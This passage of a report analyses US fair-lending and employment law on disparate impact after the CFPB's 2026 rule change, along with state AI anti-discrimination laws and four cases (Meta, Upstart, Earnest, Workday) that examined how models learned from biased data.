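The CFPB argues mainly from the wording of the statutes. Title VII forbids certain practices that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker's status, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making a home "otherwise" unavailable. Both phrases describe consequences. ECOA forbids creditors to discriminate "on the basis of" race and other attributes, which the CFPB reads as a rule about the creditor's reasons. The effects test had rested on congressional reports, including a 1976 Senate report which stated that courts could look at the effects of a creditor's practices, as in *Griggs*.

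The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Critics pointed out that the Fair Housing Act's section on property loans has no wording about consequences either, yet the Supreme Court held in 2015 that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB replied that the section's exemption for appraisers would be pointless without such liability, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. Critics also noted that ECOA makes punitive damages depend partly on how far a violation was intentional, which implies that some violations are not. The CFPB answered that the clause may distinguish between degrees of intent, such as purpose and recklessness.

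The CFPB has the stronger argument about ECOA's text, but the 2015 ruling shows that the missing phrase is not decisive. Courts will decide the matter, since they no longer defer to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. The federal appeals court for the western states has held that ECOA covers disparate impact, and another court held the same in a decision the Supreme Court vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed that it does without deciding. The CFPB objects that none of these courts closely analysed the statute's text.

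The CFPB also fears that, to avoid liability, lenders take race into account when they design policies. Critics replied that the agency gave no examples, and that applicants for credit do not compete for a fixed number of loans. The interviews in *The Fair Lending Model* partly support both sides. Many lenders go to great lengths to keep data on race from the people who build models, but some choose between models by comparing the racial gaps they produce.

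On 29 October 2026, the civil rights organisation National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second lawsuit against the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*).

In January 2026 the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed to rescind its disparate impact rule, arguing that courts, not the department, should decide what the Fair Housing Act requires. The rule sets out what each side in a lawsuit must prove, and requires the person suing to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Without it, courts in different regions could decide these questions differently.

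### What the agencies cannot repeal

Agencies can stop bringing cases and withdraw their own regulations, but they cannot change a statute or overrule the Supreme Court.

| Area | Source of disparate impact liability | Position after the federal changes |
|---|---|---|
| Employment: race, sex, religion | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Only Congress can repeal it; workers can still sue |
| Employment: age | Supreme Court ruling of 2005 | Still binding |
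| Housing, including mortgages | Supreme Court ruling of 2015 | Still binding, even if HUD withdraws its rule |
| Other credit | Lower court rulings on ECOA | Disputed; the CFPB denies that it exists |

A mortgage lender therefore still has a reason under federal law to look for a fairer model, but a company that only issues credit cards may not. The pressure has dropped even for mortgage lenders, because private lawsuits never motivated them as much as examinations did.

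### State laws that still reach neutral models

Some states have their own rules. Since 1 January 2026, an amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group in decisions such as hiring and promotion, or to use postcodes as a proxy for such a group. An employer can therefore break the law by using a model that its developers never meant to be unfair.

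California's regulations on automated decisions in employment have been in force since October 2025. They apply the state's existing ban on disparate impact to hiring software. An employer can use the results of careful bias testing to defend itself in court, and its case is weaker if it never tested. California's housing regulations also cover discriminatory effects.

New Jersey adopted a detailed rule on disparate impact in December 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule forces lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids. This argument resembles the CFPB's argument against the effects test, but it is harder to make about mortgages because the Supreme Court has accepted disparate impact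 claims under the Fair Housing Act.

Colorado's law is the least settled of the four. Its AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, including unlawful differences in impact. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it, and in 2025 they postponed its start to 30 June 2026. An executive order of December 2025 singled out the act for criticism. Because the act is under so much pressure to change, its 2024 text is not a safe guide to a company's duties in late 2026.

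### Searching without a duty to search

Lenders that compare models by race have always been able to justify it as part of complying with the law. The new rule weakens that justification for car loans and credit cards. To use the *Ricci* defence from employment law, which requires strong evidence of liability for disparate impact, a lender would now have to persuade a court that the CFPB is wrong about ECOA.

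The CFPB's new commentary on Regulation B still prohibits neutral criteria that function as proxies if a lender designed or applied them with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people because of a protected attribute. "Advantaging" could cover a lender that adds an input because it raises the approval rate of Black applicants. A lender that drops an input because it widens the gap in approval rates and adds no accuracy can more easily defend the change, since it can do so without mentioning race.

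Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could keep estimating race to check their models. It declined, saying that the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. The practice is therefore still apparently lawful, but it no longer has the official encouragement that made BISG standard. The CFPB also said that changing policies to even out results is the kind of balancing that the Constitution forbids. That argument has less force against a lender's voluntary search, because the Equal Protection Clause binds governments, not private companies.

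Giving up the search carries risks too. Applicants have five years to sue under ECOA, and a court may reject the CFPB's interpretation in that time. ECOA protects creditors who follow an official CFPB rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so a lender that stopped testing in August 2026 would have a defence. But that defence does not cover claims under the Fair Housing Act or state law, and a national lender would find it awkward to test its model for New Jersey and ignore the results elsewhere.

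The added danger is smallest for lenders that only choose between finished models of equal accuracy, but many of them may stop searching anyway because no examiner asks them to. One lawyer interviewed for *The Fair Lending Model* said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review".

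## US cases that examined how a model was built

Most discrimination cases compare outcomes for two groups and don't examine the training data. In four American disputes, a regulator, a monitor or a rejected applicant also questioned how the software had learned. These disputes concern housing advertisements on Facebook, two online lenders and a supplier of recruitment software.

### Facebook's housing advertisements

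The Department of Housing and Urban Development complained about Facebook's housing advertisements in 2018. In June 2022, the U.S. Department of Justice sued the company, by then called Meta, in a federal court in New York. Its *Complaint* (2022) alleges years of discrimination in violation of the Fair Housing Act.

The U.S. Department of Justice objected to three of Meta's practices. Meta let advertisers use race, sex and other protected attributes to decide who was eligible to see a housing advertisement. It offered a tool that found users similar to a group the advertiser had selected. Its own algorithms then chose which eligible users saw the advertisement.

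The similarity tool is the clearest example of learning from past data. An advertiser supplied a source group, such as its existing customers, and the software found what they had in common and looked for similar people. If 90 percent of a landlord's tenants are white, race and everything correlated with it help distinguish tenants from other users, so the software will find mostly white people. After a 2019 settlement with civil rights groups, Meta removed users' sex and age from the inputs to the housing version and renamed it Special Ad Audience. The government alleged that the renamed tool still discriminated by race and sex.

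The government also alleged that Meta fed information related to users' sex and race into its ad delivery system. It pleaded disparate impact, but also disparate treatment, alleging that Meta designed algorithms that rely on protected attributes. That wording covers the software's design as well as its results, but no court tested it. The two sides filed their settlement on the same day as the complaint. Meta agreed to retire Special Ad Audience by the end of 2022, pay a civil penalty of $115,054 and build a system to correct how it delivers housing ads.

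### How the variance reduction system works

The new system compares the people who see an advertisement (the actual audience) with everyone the advertiser's settings allow to see it (the eligible audience). Meta estimates users' race from surnames and postcodes, much as lenders do, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

The variance is the distance between the make-up of the two audiences. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's figures, calculated it with a measure called Earth Mover's Distance. If a shift between any two groups counts equally, this comes to

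variance = ½ × Σ |share of group r in the eligible audience − share of group r in the actual audience|

Suppose the eligible audience is 20 percent Black, 60 percent white and 20 percent other, and the actual audience is 10, 75 and 15 percent. The variance is ½ × (10 + 15 + 5) = 15 percent, which means 15 of every 100 views would have to go to someone from a different group for the audiences to match.

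The system repeats this measurement while the advertisement runs and changes how strongly it competes for space in different users' feeds. Early corrections are much easier. If the advertisement will get 10,000 views and Meta notices the shortfall after 1,000, about 21 percent of the remaining views must go to Black users to reach 20 percent overall. If Meta notices after 8,000 views, 60 percent of the rest must go to Black users.

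Guidehouse confirmed Meta's figures for estimated race in one reporting period. The variance was at most 10 percent for 81.3 percent of the advertisements covered, and at most 5 percent for 58.8 percent. Guidehouse did not have the disaggregated data for the period, so it supplemented its analysis with synthetic data representing ten days of delivery. Its check is better evidence that Meta calculated correctly than that the underlying data were right. Errors in the estimates of race could also hide part of the real variance.

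The system does not change who is eligible to see an advertisement. If an advertiser could still use a similarity tool to build a mostly white audience, the people shown the advertisement would also be mostly white. The settlement therefore had to cover the tool separately.

The government had objected to Meta using information about race to predict who would be interested in a home, but the remedy it accepted uses estimated race to offset those predictions. A white user may miss an advertisement because too many white users have already seen it. This is closer to setting separate approval thresholds by race than to using race only in training, because the system makes the correction while choosing who sees the advertisement. The court approved the settlement, but neither side had any reason to argue that the remedy was itself disparate treatment.

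Next TV reported that court oversight was due to last until June 2026. If it ended on schedule, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run the system. There appears to be no public account of whether Meta has kept it running since.

### The monitor at Upstart

The lender Upstart uses unconventional information, such as education, to assess borrowers. This worried two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, which signed an agreement with Upstart in December 2020 instead of going to court (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The agreement appointed the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor and let the firm choose its own tests of whether the model's lending outcomes complied with the credit and housing statutes.

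The monitor first looked for proxies and found no single variable that closely stood in for a protected attribute. This mattered because the use of education had prompted the agreement. But the monitor warned that such a test cannot rule out proxies formed by several variables together (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2021).

For example, suppose that in each of two groups of borrowers, half live in a city and half attended a large college. In group 1, all the city residents went to large colleges and everyone else went to small ones. In group 2, it is the other way round. Neither residence nor college size alone predicts a borrower's group, but the two together identify it perfectly. A model with hundreds of inputs has too many combinations for anyone to check them all.

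The monitor also compared outcomes and found no disparities in pricing but lower approval rates for Black applicants, according to the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024). Upstart told National Mortgage News that the lower rates were "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities". Those inequities may well explain much of the gap, but Upstart's statement leaves open whether another model would predict default as accurately with a smaller gap.

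By September 2022 the monitor had found what would probably have been such a model. However, Relman Colfax explains that Upstart had updated its own model before the analysis was complete. Relman Colfax therefore recommended applying the search method to the current model and future updates instead of adopting that alternative. Such an audit can be out of date by the time it ends, so a lender that often refits its model needs to build the search into its own development process.

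Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the two sides could not agree on how much accuracy a lender may have to give up for a less discriminatory alternative. The disagreement was still unresolved when the project ended with its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

Both sides in such a dispute can use statistics to support their case. Suppose two models assess the same 10,000 past loans. The lender's model gets 8,000 right and the alternative gets 7,950 right. Chance alone could easily move either result by 0.8 percentage points, so the half-point gap could seem to be due to chance. But the lender can instead compare the models on just the loans where one was right and the other wrong. If there are 300 of these, and the lender's model was right on 175 and the alternative on 125, chance would produce a split at least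 this uneven only about 4 times in 1,000. The loss of accuracy is then real, though small. Whether approving more Black borrowers justifies 50 more mistakes in 10,000 depends on what a business legitimately needs, and no court has answered that question for credit models.

Upstart does not ask borrowers for their race, so the monitor estimated it. The monitor used these estimates to test and compare models, and the model that scored applicants did not take race as an input. If developers act on the monitor's findings, it is legally safer for them to only choose between finished models than to use the estimated racial gap to adjust a model's weights.

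### A borrower's college as an input

Education was also at issue in Massachusetts, where the student lender Earnest Operations agreed in July 2025 to pay the state $2.5 million. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) describes a three-stage process, in use since 2014, that combined AI models with "knockout rules", which automatically reject an applicant regardless of the rest of the application.

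The state's Attorney General alleged that Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. Such models reproduce the habits of the staff who made those decisions, as the program at St George's medical school did.

A second allegation concerned an input called the Cohort Default Rate. Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), lawyers at Paul Hastings, describe it as the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. Suppose a lender deducts one point for each percentage point of that rate. College P has a default rate of 12 percent and college Q one of 4 percent. If 40 percent of Black applicants and 10 percent of white applicants attended P, and the rest attended Q, the average deduction is

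Black applicants: 0.4 × 12 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2 points

white applicants: 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.8 points

Two graduates of P lose the same 12 points whatever their race, so the usual comparison shows no disparate treatment. The state alleged disparate impact. The variable works like a small model inside the larger one, because someone averages former students' defaults and applies the result to a new applicant. Even an applicant who would certainly repay loses points because former students defaulted. The Finnish tribunal objected to something similar when a lender scored a man by the payment records of other men. But a college, unlike sex, is not a protected attribute, so a lender could try to justify this input as a predictor of default.

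Earnest never had to make that argument. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that the company had agreed to stop using the Cohort Default Rate and a knockout rule based on immigration status, and to adopt written policies and a detailed governance structure for its AI. The two bans cover an input and a rule, so training on past staff decisions would fall under the new governance procedures. Ballard Spahr notes that the agreement was not an admission.

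The state relied on its own consumer protection statute and on federal law, including the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The CFPB dropped the theory from its regulation on 21 July 2026, but courts may still read the Act differently. Cobalt Intelligence's *Massachusetts Took $2.5M Over AI Underwriting* therefore goes too far in saying that the theory is no longer part of federal law. Even so, another state bringing a similar case today would be wise to rely mainly on state law.

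### What Workday's software learned from employers

The recruitment case is the only one of the four in which a court has ruled on disputed claims. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's recruitment platform and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job similar to the one he was already doing as a contractor for the same company.

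Mobley blames the data the software learned from. He alleges that one tool tracks which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them. He also alleges that its algorithms learn only from a company's existing employees. The tool could pick up a bias against older candidates from an employer's choices, as Facebook's algorithm picks up patterns from users' clicks. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) records Workday's answer that this tool only connects employers to other companies' AI.

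In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court for northern California allowed the disparate impact claims against Workday to go ahead. The employment statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer, and Lin held that a software vendor can be an agent if employers delegate to its software the job of rejecting candidates or recommending them for interview. She therefore rejected Workday's argument that it merely sells software. By contrast, she said, the maker of a spreadsheet program takes no part in the decision when an employer uses the program to sort applicants by date of birth.

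Lin supported the ruling with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly supplies a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers using it don't know that it does. If agents could not be held liable, she thought, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination. Her reasoning gives American applicants a way to sue the developer that the EU equality directives may not offer.

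Mobley's allegation of biased training data, together with the number and timing of his rejections, helped make it plausible that the software caused them and that it disadvantaged people who share his protected attributes. Lin also accepted that the software could plausibly detect his race from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his age from his graduation year, 1995. But a judge takes the allegations as true at that stage, so she made no finding about what the software had learned.

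She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew about its tools' effects, but in that circuit awareness is not enough to show disparate treatment. He may ask to restore the claims if evidence of intent emerges. By this reasoning, a developer who learns that the training data are biased and sells the model anyway has not necessarily discriminated intentionally, although the model may still have an unlawful disparate impact.

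### Getting at the evidence

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over so they could join his age claim. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination statute does not allow job applicants to claim disparate impact, HR Dive reported.

Proving the claims is harder. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). The same order did not require Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, which the customers own under their contracts (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A company can therefore withhold bias-test results from the people suing it, at least if its lawyers run the tests. This makes testing safer for developers, but applicants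 have to infer how the model behaves from outside the company.

In the latest ruling on the claims themselves, on 22 June 2026, Lin held that Workday could be directly liable under California's employment law, whether or not its customers are, because it allegedly designed, developed and ran the software from its headquarters there. Maatman, Brown and Underwood point out in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that this liability may extend even to applicants who live in other states. The place of development thus helped decide which law applies, but the alleged wrong was still the screening and rejection of applicants, which the plaintiffs say Workday also carried out from California. Lin also let one plaintiff argue that such tools can infer illness from signs such as medical leave.

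In November 2026, Workday cited differences in training data to oppose the plaintiffs' request to sue on behalf of nationwide classes, which it said would include millions of applicants. It argued that the three features they challenge came from two different companies, learned from different data and work only if a customer switches them on, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). If one data set was biased and another was not, the applicants do not all have the same complaint. Lin had provisionally approved the age group because the question of disparate impact looked the same for everyone in it.

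Workday also asked Lin to break up the group bringing the age claim, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of them. It adds that the plaintiffs' declarations report the same results from 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 that had not. If true, this counts against the plaintiffs, but people who join a lawsuit are not a random sample of applicants, and most of them were by definition unsuccessful. Workday also objects that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages. The plaintiffs can reply that the obvious source of ages was the customers' applicant records, which Workday did not have to produce. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

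### Settlements and rulings

| Dispute | What outsiders questioned | Result | Whom the result binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Alleged use of sex and race in its algorithms | Settlement that the court entered as a judgment | Meta and the federal government |
| Upstart | Proxies, approval gaps and alternative models | Private monitoring agreement, now over | The three parties, while it lasted |
| Earnest | Training on staff decisions; the college variable | Settlement filed in a state court | Earnest and Massachusetts |
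| Workday | Learning from employers' biased data | Preliminary rulings; case continues | The parties, though other courts may follow the reasoning |

Meta's settlement had more force than an ordinary contract because the court could enforce it. But a judge who approves a settlement does not decide whether the allegations were true, so the next company that trains a similar tool can contest every point. The same is true of Earnest's agreement. Other lenders may copy the methods the monitor used at Upstart, but no law requires them to.

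The Workday orders' reasoning on agents matters to every vendor whose software screens applicants, but other courts do not have to follow a district court's rulings. So far, Lin has decided only which claims may proceed and in what form.

No court appears to have held that training a model was in itself unlawful discrimination. A victory for Mobley would probably not change that, because in his remaining claims he challenges the screening of applicants and cites the training data to explain why the screening went wrong.
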